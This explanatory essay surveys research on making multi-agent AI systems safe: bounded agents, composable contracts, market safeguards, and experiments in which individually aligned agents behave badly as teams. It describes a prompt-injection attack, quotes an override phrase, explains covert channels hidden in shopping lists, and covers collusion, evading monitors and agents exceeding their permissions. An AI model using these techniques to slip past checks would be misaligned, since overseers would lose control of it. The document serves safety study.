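Engineers test each part of a machine, join the parts by known rules, and work out from this what the whole machine will do. Several researchers want to build AI systems the same way, from agents that each have a small job somebody can check. A designer would then rely less on the agents learning to cooperate and more on the rules that join them.

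### Two early plans

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method is meant for training AI on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge directly. It begins with an agent that people trust on small questions and repeats three steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the agent, and combines the answers.
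2. Developers train a new agent to give, in one go, the answer that the person and the copies reached together.
3. Copies of the new agent replace the old ones, and the person moves on to harder questions.

The plan works only if hard questions can be split into pieces that make sense on their own. It also requires a group of trustworthy copies to give trustworthy answers, which isn't guaranteed even if each copy is very reliable. If an answer depends on 1,000 smaller ones, each independently right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 37% of the time. The group therefore also needs a way to catch mistakes.

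Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The agents learned to solve them almost as well as agents trained on the correct answers, but the researchers already knew how to split these problems up.

Later tests on ordinary language went less well. The research organisation Ought, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), showed people single steps of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. The participants caught some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries. The results matched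 human summaries in quality for about 5% of books. They often read like a list of events, perhaps because what makes a story coherent isn't visible in any one passage.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could come to do everything people want from AI without anyone building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. A translation service, for example, needs to know a lot about the world but doesn't need plans to change it. Drexler assumes that the services together can be as capable as a general agent without the combined system developing its own goals.

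Developers have since moved partly away from Drexler's picture by building general-purpose language models and deploying them as agents that work for hours on open-ended tasks. Many companies still use these models as the kind of service he described, but a service that can also write code, browse the web and persuade people isn't narrow in the sense his argument needs unless someone deliberately makes it so.

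### Deliberately limited agents

The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, June 2026) proposes building systems that can be trusted because their parts can be checked. It calls an agent bounded if its information, computing power, authority or available actions are limited. A *bounded multi-agent system* joins such agents through explicit interfaces. One agent plans, another looks things up, a third writes code, a fourth checks the result, and a fifth carries out only what the checker has approved.

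Their clearest example is an agent with what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, it reads text from strangers, and it can send messages to the outside world. A stranger could email such an agent a hidden instruction to forward its owner's passwords, and it might obey. If three agents divide these abilities between them, the same attack has to pass through at least one interface, where another agent or an ordinary program can block it.

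Three devices keep the agents apart:

- A *typed interface* accepts only messages of a stated form. If an order must consist of a product code, a quantity and a price, it has no room for "ignore your previous instructions".
- *Permissions* list the data and tools that each agent may use.
- An *audit trail* records which agent proposed, checked, approved and carried out each action.

Under this scheme, Hyland and colleagues judge an agent by its abilities and its permissions together. They would accept a powerful planner that can't carry out its plans, but they think a weak agent with too many permissions may be dangerous.

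They admit that this yields less general capability per unit of computing power, and they consider the tradeoff well worth it. They also grant that some tasks, such as open-ended research, are hard to divide, and that the knowledge needed for useful work often can't be separated from the knowledge needed for harm. In such cases they would separate knowledge from authority, so that an agent that knows how to do something dangerous needs another agent's approval to do it.

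An *orchestrator* also has to divide the work among the agents, and it is the weak point of the design. If it sees everything, can use every tool and directs every other agent, the designer has rebuilt the single dominant agent one level up. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting orchestrators to routing tasks, having several check one another, making the rules for assigning tasks public, and referring decisions that matter for safety to people. These precautions are sensible, but an orchestrator that knows very little about a task will probably divide it badly.

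Even with every agent inside its limits, the whole may not be safe. Hyland and colleagues write this as

$$P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n \nRightarrow G,$$

meaning that the parts' separate promises $P_1$ to $P_n$ do not in general imply the property $G$ that the designer wants for the whole. Suppose two purchasing agents each promise to spend at most 100 dollars a day, and the shop can afford 150. Both can keep their promises while the shop overspends by 50. A shared balance seems to solve this, but if both agents look at the balance at the same moment, each sees 150 dollars and spends 100. The promises combine properly only if an agent must reserve the money before it spends it. Hyland and colleagues conclude that the field needs theorems about when local promises add up to a global one, and that without them modularity is only a rule of thumb.

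Interfaces can also leak information. Suppose an agent knows a customer's four-digit PIN and is allowed to send another agent only shopping lists. Five products can appear in 120 different orders, so two lists of five have 14,400 combinations, enough to encode any PIN. Sorting the lists alphabetically would close this channel, but the agent could encode the PIN in the quantities instead.

### When a team beats one agent

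If teams of agents usually did better work than single agents, we could get the safety benefits of teams without losing performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Both had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps. Some teams had an orchestrator, some discussed the task as equals, some did both, and in others the agents worked separately before a program joined their answers together.

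| Task | One agent's average score | Best team's average score | Change across the four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The records of individual runs help explain the difference. A financial analyst can send one agent to read company filings while another reads the news. One agent can craft a wall in Minecraft in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting. The teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and used up their steps on messages about the job.

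Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this only loosely, since one team design still gained a little on office tasks, where single agents started at 63%. Their statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in scores on data it hadn't seen, but it picks the best design for 87% of new cases. The newest models in the 260 combinations were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the designs' relative performance was much the same on frontier models outside that set. If the 45% pattern holds, stronger models should need teams less for the same tasks, and teams will be most useful for tasks that are still hard for a single agent.

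In this study, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The separate agents were also an especially weak kind of team, because they did not vote on their answers or compare them in any other way. Still, an orchestrator that checked the work did contain errors better, which is awkward for Hyland and colleagues, because the orchestrator is the agent whose power they most want to limit.

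*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) examines whether teams of agents win only by using more computing power. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and teams the same budget of "thinking" text on questions that require combining several facts, and the single agent matched or beat the teams. They explain this with a theorem from information theory, by which a message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had. An agent that reads everything itself loses no information by passing messages. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team uses more computing power.

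Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to separate the benefit of agents talking to each other from the benefit of trying several times. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared when the model answered several times and its answers were put to a vote. In one set of results, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the answers those agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy.

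Talking can't add information when every agent reads the same question, but it can in a bounded system, where the designer has given different agents different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this too, using one openly available model and puzzles in which each agent held part of the evidence. Debate did better than pooling separate answers, which took less computation, but worse than guessing among the four options. The study is a single-author preprint, and stronger models may share evidence better. But if agents are bad at combining divided information, dividing it for safety will lead to worse answers as well as extra messages.

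*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can do about as well as a team of agents while using much less text, until the library contains too many similar skills. A developer who cares only about cost would often choose the single agent, although this puts every ability back in one place.

None of these experiments measured safety, and the teams mostly consisted of general models with different roles rather than agents with deliberately restricted abilities. Hyland and colleagues list a fair comparison between bounded teams and single models as an open problem. For now, the results suggest that using bounded teams will sacrifice little or no performance on work that divides naturally, but a substantial amount on work that must happen in order.

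### Promises with conditions

Engineers can already derive a property of a whole system from guarantees about its parts, using *assume-guarantee contracts*. Each contract commits a part to behave in a certain way provided its surroundings meet a stated condition. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) traces the idea to the checking of computer hardware and software. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies it to agents built on language models. In its example, an agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit, and assumes that another service reports that limit correctly. If the service reports the wrong limit, the agent can overpay without breaking its contract.

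*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how several contracts fit together. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if the residents need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model turns these instructions into a plan, and three layers check the plan.

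| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request comes from an authorised person | The plan enters only permitted rooms and breaks no policy |
| Operational | The plan is as the user layer guarantees | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for, within a speed limit |
| Functional | Those conditions and the speed limit hold | The robot hits nobody, limits its force, and stops safely if something goes wrong |

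The proof works down the table. If the caregiver is authorised, the user layer guarantees a permitted plan. The operational layer assumed just that, so its own guarantee now applies. It finds that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure and removes that visit, and it slows the robot down in a dim corridor. The functional layer assumed suitable conditions and a safe speed, so its guarantee applies too, and the robot hits nobody. In symbols, with $A$ for what a layer assumes and $G$ for what it guarantees, the proof needs

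$$A_1 \text{ is true}, \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2, \qquad G_2 \Rightarrow A_3.$$

If one of these links is missing, every layer may satisfy its contract while the robot causes harm. For example, if a thief has stolen the caregiver's password, $A_1$ is false and none of the conclusions in the table follow.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that there must be at least three layers because the relevant facts become available at different times. Someone can check a plan against policy before the robot moves, but the robot learns whether a corridor is clear only when it gets there, and whether it collides with something depends on how it then moves. The argument is convincing for robots, but the need for the third layer is less obvious in a software agent that never physically touches anything.

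Agents in a team often depend on one another in circles, which are harder to check than a chain like this. Suppose the pricing agent promises never to sell below cost as long as the stock agent's records are correct, and the stock agent promises correct records as long as the pricing agent never sells below cost. This arrangement can still be sound if both promises hold at the start and each agent keeps its promise at the next step whenever the other has kept its promise so far, because then neither can be the first to fail. But this reasoning doesn't work for promises to do something eventually. If a supplier promises to ship once the shop has paid, and the shop promises to pay once the goods have arrived, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

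A third party can break such a deadlock. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a program called an Airlock that can hold the payment until the agent proves it has done the agreed work, then release it without asking the client again. The Airlock checks a proof before it lets any action through. Its guarantee doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agents, so it also covers malicious ones.

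### How failures add up

Language models are too unpredictable for promises without exceptions, so Bensalem and colleagues give each guarantee a probability. Suppose each of the robot's three layers fails on at most 1% of jobs. At worst, the failures never fall on the same job, so they spoil 1% + 1% + 1% = 3% of jobs. If some jobs suffer two failures at once, fewer jobs go wrong in total. The whole therefore fails at most 3% of the time, however the failures depend on one another. With $p_i$ as the probability that layer $i$ keeps its guarantee, the rule is

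$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2.$$

This is a real and very general composition theorem, but its guarantee for the whole system can be much weaker than the guarantees for the parts. Bensalem and colleagues' illustrative figures for their robot are 95%, 90% and 92%, which together guarantee only 77%. With 100 agents that each fail 1% of the time, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The arithmetic is different when parts back each other up. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors (10% of 10%) get through. If both miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10% get through.

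| | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers that must all work: chance that the whole fails | 3% | 2.97% | 1% |
| Two checkers, one of which must work: chance that an error gets through | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Shared weaknesses therefore do no extra harm in a chain of layers, but they can make a system of backups fail. Bensalem and colleagues worry about layers that run on one language model mainly because the 3% rule is then so pessimistic that it can reject a safe system. Hyland and colleagues worry about a checker with the same blind spot as the agent it checks, and they recommend using different models, data, tools or sources of evidence. The lunchroom shop had this problem when Claudius and Cash, which ran on the same model, both approved the onion contract. Using models from different companies should help, but Bensalem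 and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data.

Testing the two checkers separately can't show whether they are independent or identical, because each would miss 100 of 1,000 planted errors in either case. The designer has to give both checkers the same errors and count how many both miss, which will be about 10 if they are independent and 100 if they are identical. Checking parts separately is therefore not enough when one is meant to back up another.

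Even the joint test covers only the errors the designer thought to plant. An agent that is trying to get something past the checkers, and has learned which errors both miss, will choose one of those every time, so the 1% figure then means very little.

### Why agents strain the proofs

A bridge bolt behaves in much the same way every day and doesn't look for errors its inspectors miss. With parts like that, a tester who sees 300 independent trials without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Bensalem and colleagues explain why this reasoning doesn't apply to language-model agents. The same instruction can produce a different plan each time, and each step depends on the steps before it, so 300 steps of one long job are not 300 independent trials. When the developer updates the model, testers have to measure all the probabilities again. An agent may also behave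 better when it recognises that it is being tested.

The assumptions are also hard to write down. A refund limit is a number, but "the customer's request is honest" and "the plan does what the caregiver meant" have no agreed formal meaning. An ordinary contract also guarantees nothing if its assumption is even slightly false. Bensalem and colleagues would like *robust contracts*, in which a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This is easy for speed or distance, because one can measure how far a robot has strayed. For language, it would first require a measure of how far apart two meanings are. Counting changed words would not be enough, because a plan to bring water "during the rest period" differs by one word from a plan to bring it "before the rest period", but would disturb a sleeping resident.

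*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* avoids part of this problem by looking only at which tools an agent calls and in what order. For example, a monitor can check mechanically that every refund request eventually gets a response. It can detect a missing refund, but not an agent that talked a customer out of asking for one.

The Airlock has a similar limit. Its makers say enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. They hope reviewed templates will cover common operations such as payments and bookings. That seems realistic, but their construction covers one agent under one contract, so it leaves open how a whole team's contracts combine.

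Agents can also influence one another. Bensalem and colleagues limit their framework to single agents because the user layer checks whether a person authorised a request, but not whether a message from another agent is true. Several agents could lead another agent to a false conclusion by each sending it accurate facts chosen for that purpose, without any message breaking a rule. The researchers suggest another layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person, and they regard this as the most important unfinished part of their work. Even if that layer showed where each instruction came from, agents could still mislead one another with genuine messages.

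If the agents collude, their promises may no longer be independent. A checker that has agreed to approve whatever the planner sends might still pass every test a designer runs on it alone. Whether individually aligned agents behave badly as a group is partly an experimental question, which researchers have begun to test. Because such behavior is possible, a proof must cover every way the agents could communicate, including through ordinary text such as shopping lists.

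These difficulties are least serious for contracts that a simple program can enforce from outside, such as a spending limit or a ban on contacting strangers, and most serious for contracts that depend on an agent's judgement. A designer can therefore have fairly strong guarantees about what a team can do, but much weaker ones about whether it acts well within those limits.

### Safeguards for agents nobody designed together

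Hyland and colleagues imagine a designer who chooses the agents and connects them, but on the open internet, agents from many companies will meet without anyone having planned the team. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from this case in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that the first artificial general intelligence, a system able to do whatever people routinely do, might be a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. It could arise suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, and people might not notice at first. This reverses Drexler's hope, because a general agent would emerge from a collection of limited services.

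Because nobody could certify such a patchwork in advance, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards around it.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | Gated access to the outside world, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, alignment of each agent |
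| Monitoring and oversight | Notice what the other rules missed | Searches for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable, trained human overseers |
| Regulation | Hold people responsible | Legal liability, insurance, limits on how much computing power one group may gather |

Many of the devices resemble those of a bounded system. Agents register a role, such as data analyst, and can use only that role's tools. Records that nobody can alter link each agent's actions to a legal owner. The main difference is that Tomašev and colleagues do not prove that the layers make the whole system safe. They rely on *defence in depth*, a series of imperfect barriers one behind another, and expect to keep adjusting the rules as agents learn to exploit them.

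Tomašev and colleagues are also more doubtful about what a monitor can learn from messages. Hyland and colleagues think a team of agents is easier to govern than one large model because people can read what the agents write to one another. But economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to look for suspicious patterns in agents' actions as well as their messages. They would also keep the exact triggers for an investigation secret, as auditors do, because agents that know a threshold will stay just below it.

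The proposal has its own problems. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers can tell them apart. Every useful connection to the outside world is also a way for agents to cause harm. The people who must approve important actions may be too slow, or the agents may manipulate them.

Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. If each of the four layers stops 90% of dangerous incidents and they fail independently, one incident in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if 2% of incidents exploit a weakness that all four share, at least one in 50 gets through, or at least 200 times as many.

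The layers could share a weakness because the proposal uses AI judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract and AI monitors to watch the market, and these may run on the same models as the agents they supervise. The proposal also needs some central institutions, such as a register of identities. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture these institutions and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Moving one of the four existing layers to a different model, under a different owner, might stop most of the incidents that exploit a shared weakness, whereas adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would not stop any of them.

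## Do agents that are aligned one by one stay aligned as a group?

Developers mostly train and test language models one at a time. A model that refuses harmful requests and tells its user the truth passes the usual tests, but these tests don't cover what it does as a member of a team. Agents that behave well alone can form a group that behaves badly in at least four ways:

1. They serve different people, whose interests conflict.
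2. They share a goal, but each has only part of the information.
3. Each does a harmless part of a harmful job.
4. They influence one another, and so behave differently together than alone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures differently, into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate against somebody else's wishes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Agents have conflicting loyalties mostly when several organisations are involved, but the other failures can easily happen inside one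 firm. Experiments are needed to find out how often groups actually fail, since classifications like these don't show it.

### Two loyal assistants

Suppose Ann and Bob each have an AI assistant that books restaurants. An assistant can book one table, or it can hold tables at several restaurants and cancel all but the best one at the last minute. Holding several gets the assistant's user a better evening but leaves fewer tables for the other person. The numbers measure how much each person enjoys the evening.

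| | Bob's assistant books one | Bob's assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant books one | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |
| Ann's assistant holds several | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |

Ann's assistant gets her 1 point more by holding several tables, whatever Bob's assistant does. The same is true of Bob's assistant, so both hold several, and Ann and Bob get 1 each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two sales agents in one shop can face the same problem with discounts, but their owner can order both to stop discounting, while Ann and Bob have no common boss who could give such an order.

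Each assistant is aligned with its own user. If Ann's assistant had booked only one table, she would have had a worse evening. Yet the two assistants together produce a result that both users would gladly exchange for another, and making each assistant more loyal wouldn't help.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect such dilemmas to matter more as more people use AI assistants, and warn that competition may push developers towards aggressive ones. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a set of dilemmas that two language models play over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent trained on its own reward, was enough to make the agents greedy without anyone intending it.

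For larger groups, researchers often use the public goods game, in which players can keep their tokens or put them in a common pot. If each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of four players, the group gains 0.6 from it but the contributor loses 0.6. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, become free-riders in such games. Agarwal noticed that models also often made the selfish choice after long reasoning about the red and blue buttons. More thinking may therefore make this problem worse.

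These games are a reasonable model of the restaurant problem. Each agent in them plays for its own score, while Ann's assistant plays for Ann, but a loyal assistant treats its user's score as its own. The games concern alignment more than competence, since the agents are often quite good at achieving their goals.

### Knowing different things

Agents that serve the same people can still fail them if they don't share what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with a kind of puzzle that social psychologists have long used on people. In one puzzle, four agents decide whether to evacuate people to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill. All four know that both towns are ready for visitors and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North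 Hill. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire has blocked the truck.

The right answer is North Hill, but an agent can work this out only by combining its fact with the other agents' facts. The agents don't know that they have different information.

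Li and colleagues ran 65 such puzzles with 15 models. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. People also find this hard, though less so. On three of the puzzles, human groups were right 38.5% of the time and individuals with all the facts 60.4%, compared with 23.3% and 73.3% for GPT-4.1.

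The agents could use the facts well enough but had trouble sharing them. When every agent had to disclose all its facts in its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on 18 puzzles. Otherwise, agents tended to discuss what everyone already knew and then agree. This problem seemed to get worse in larger groups. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven, although the puzzles differed between group sizes.

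These results show a failure of competence. Every agent was trying to save the people, but the group sent them to a bridge that was about to flood. The distinction between incompetence and bad intentions matters to developers because training the agents to be kinder would not have helped. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking what the others know.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful job

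*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone with bad intentions can divide a task between models that are each safe alone, and use them together to do things that neither could do reliably by itself. Dividing work between agents can have a similar effect even if nobody means any harm. Suppose a bank has one agent rank districts by profit, a second price loans in each district, and a third write the advertisements. No agent has a discriminatory task, but the bank may end up charging one ethnic group more.

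Shen and colleagues based ten consulting jobs on cases like this, in which US regulators took action against companies, and added two software jobs. They gave the same jobs to single Claude models and to teams of copies. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics, as measured by the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Opus 4.1, the single agent's consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the team's on a seven-point ethics scale.

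Single agents also refused more often, and refusals get a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals blind also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, did those tasks without considering the ethics. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

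With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting jobs and in one of the two software jobs, but stayed the same in the other. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Despite the improvement with Opus 4.5, later results from some of the same researchers make it doubtful that better training of single models will solve most of the problem.

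*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the two software jobs. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. One job was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and every missed case was fatal.

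No program could follow the instructions to catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 27 of those would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. A budget of $1,000 per patient covers only 14 treatments, so at least half the sepsis patients would go untreated.

In the other job, the program had to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90. False articles tended to get more views, so the agents had to choose between popularity and accuracy. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on safety than single agents. For sepsis, safety is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that are true.

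| Model | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the smallest gap on the news job and the largest on the sepsis job, where a team would leave 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients untreated than a single agent would. A developer who had tested only the single agent, or tested teams only on the news job, wouldn't have expected this.

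A team that treats fewer patients stays closer to its budget, so calling this misalignment assumes that the single agent's choice is the standard. Most people would probably agree that missing fatal cases is worse than overspending, so the result is mainly about alignment, although poor work was part of the cause.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else when others are around. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis job shrank from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news job.

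The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its notes, though it had to quote evidence for each note. The explanation is still plausible, because developers train agents to stick to their instructions. A programmer agent that stays within its own part of the code is doing what its developer usually wants.

### When company changes behaviour

Agents may also change their behavior because of what other agents do or say. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a game in pairs. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent had a record of only its last five games and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. With all four models tested, the whole group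 eventually settled on one letter.

Any letter would have done equally well, but some won much more often than others. With Llama 3.1 and a choice between Q and M, an agent without any memory picked M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance. By the third game, agents picked M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to earlier games. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent picked M 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. This small bias grew because agents usually repeated whatever had just worked.

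So the agents were unbiased only before they had any history. In principle, someone could have found the bias without a group by testing one agent on every possible history. With two letters and five games there are 1,024 histories, but with ten letters there are 10 billion.

It doesn't matter which letter wins, so this experiment measures neither alignment nor competence. The outcome would matter if agents settled in the same way on how to treat customers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up, reports that interaction can also override the preferences a model has on its own. The effect didn't grow steadily with group size, so a test with ten agents may be a poor guide to how a hundred would behave.

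Conformity can also trap a group in an opinion that its members wouldn't choose by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others thought and chose a side. Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

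$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority and $h$ how much they lean towards the first opinion anyway. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets.

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if only 5 of the 50 agents hold that opinion, an agent picks it 6% of the time. This is less than the 10% who already hold it, so its support shrinks and most agents keep the second opinion. If agents lean towards the first opinion more strongly, with $h = 0.4$, the probability from the same starting point is 17%, so support grows until most agents hold the first opinion.

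For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. Groups that started out in favour of fossil fuels always moved to renewable energy, but on a question about classifying gender, groups could stay on the side they wouldn't normally choose. A group can also get stuck after temporary contact with agents that never change their minds.

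In this study, a group is "misaligned" when it holds an opinion opposite to its default, even if people would prefer that opinion. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, without arguments, and could reply only with an opinion. They had little besides the majority opinion to base their replies on, so agents that could ask for reasons might conform less.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds and rate how acceptable it would be to harm someone for the greater good. When the harm was direct, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models rated it more acceptable in groups than alone, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. When the harm was indirect,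 such as flipping a switch, ratings didn't change significantly.

Human groups shift in the same direction. A utilitarian might call this an improvement, but groups of Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall consequences. The study measured opinions rather than actions, but it matters for alignment because a model trained not to endorse direct harm can become more willing to endorse it after talking to copies of itself.

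Groups of agents can also surprise their developers outside such games. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody planned this, but the agents may not have been aligned individually, so it isn't clear evidence that aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

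### Repairing a team

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to bring their teams back to the standard of a single agent. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models.

Shen and colleagues had already seen reviewing agents run existing tests and approve whatever passed. In one case, an agent that had written a fairly balanced way of ranking news approved another agent's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

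Teams did best when the manager both wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one of the eight programmers responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back into the range of single agents. That range included single agents explicitly reminded that they were responsible for safety, so the mention of safety alone doesn't explain the teams' improvement. On the news job, most teams came within a few points of a single agent, but Opus 4.6's teams remained 8 points behind.

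In the consulting jobs, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on ethics than a single agent when the team included an ethics lead with authority over everyone else. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a case that calls for the opposite remedy. Agents were told to ask only an administrator for things they needed, and they did. But the agents that controlled those things saw the requests in a shared channel and granted them without waiting for the administrator. When the researchers told agents to edit only what their own task required, they stopped doing this completely and still finished all their own tasks.

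The same instruction would probably have made the sepsis teams worse, because agents that stick to their own tasks may leave a dangerous program alone. But if every agent is allowed to fix anything, approvals mean little. Giving one agent the authority to step in is a reasonable compromise, though its mistakes then matter more than the other agents' mistakes.

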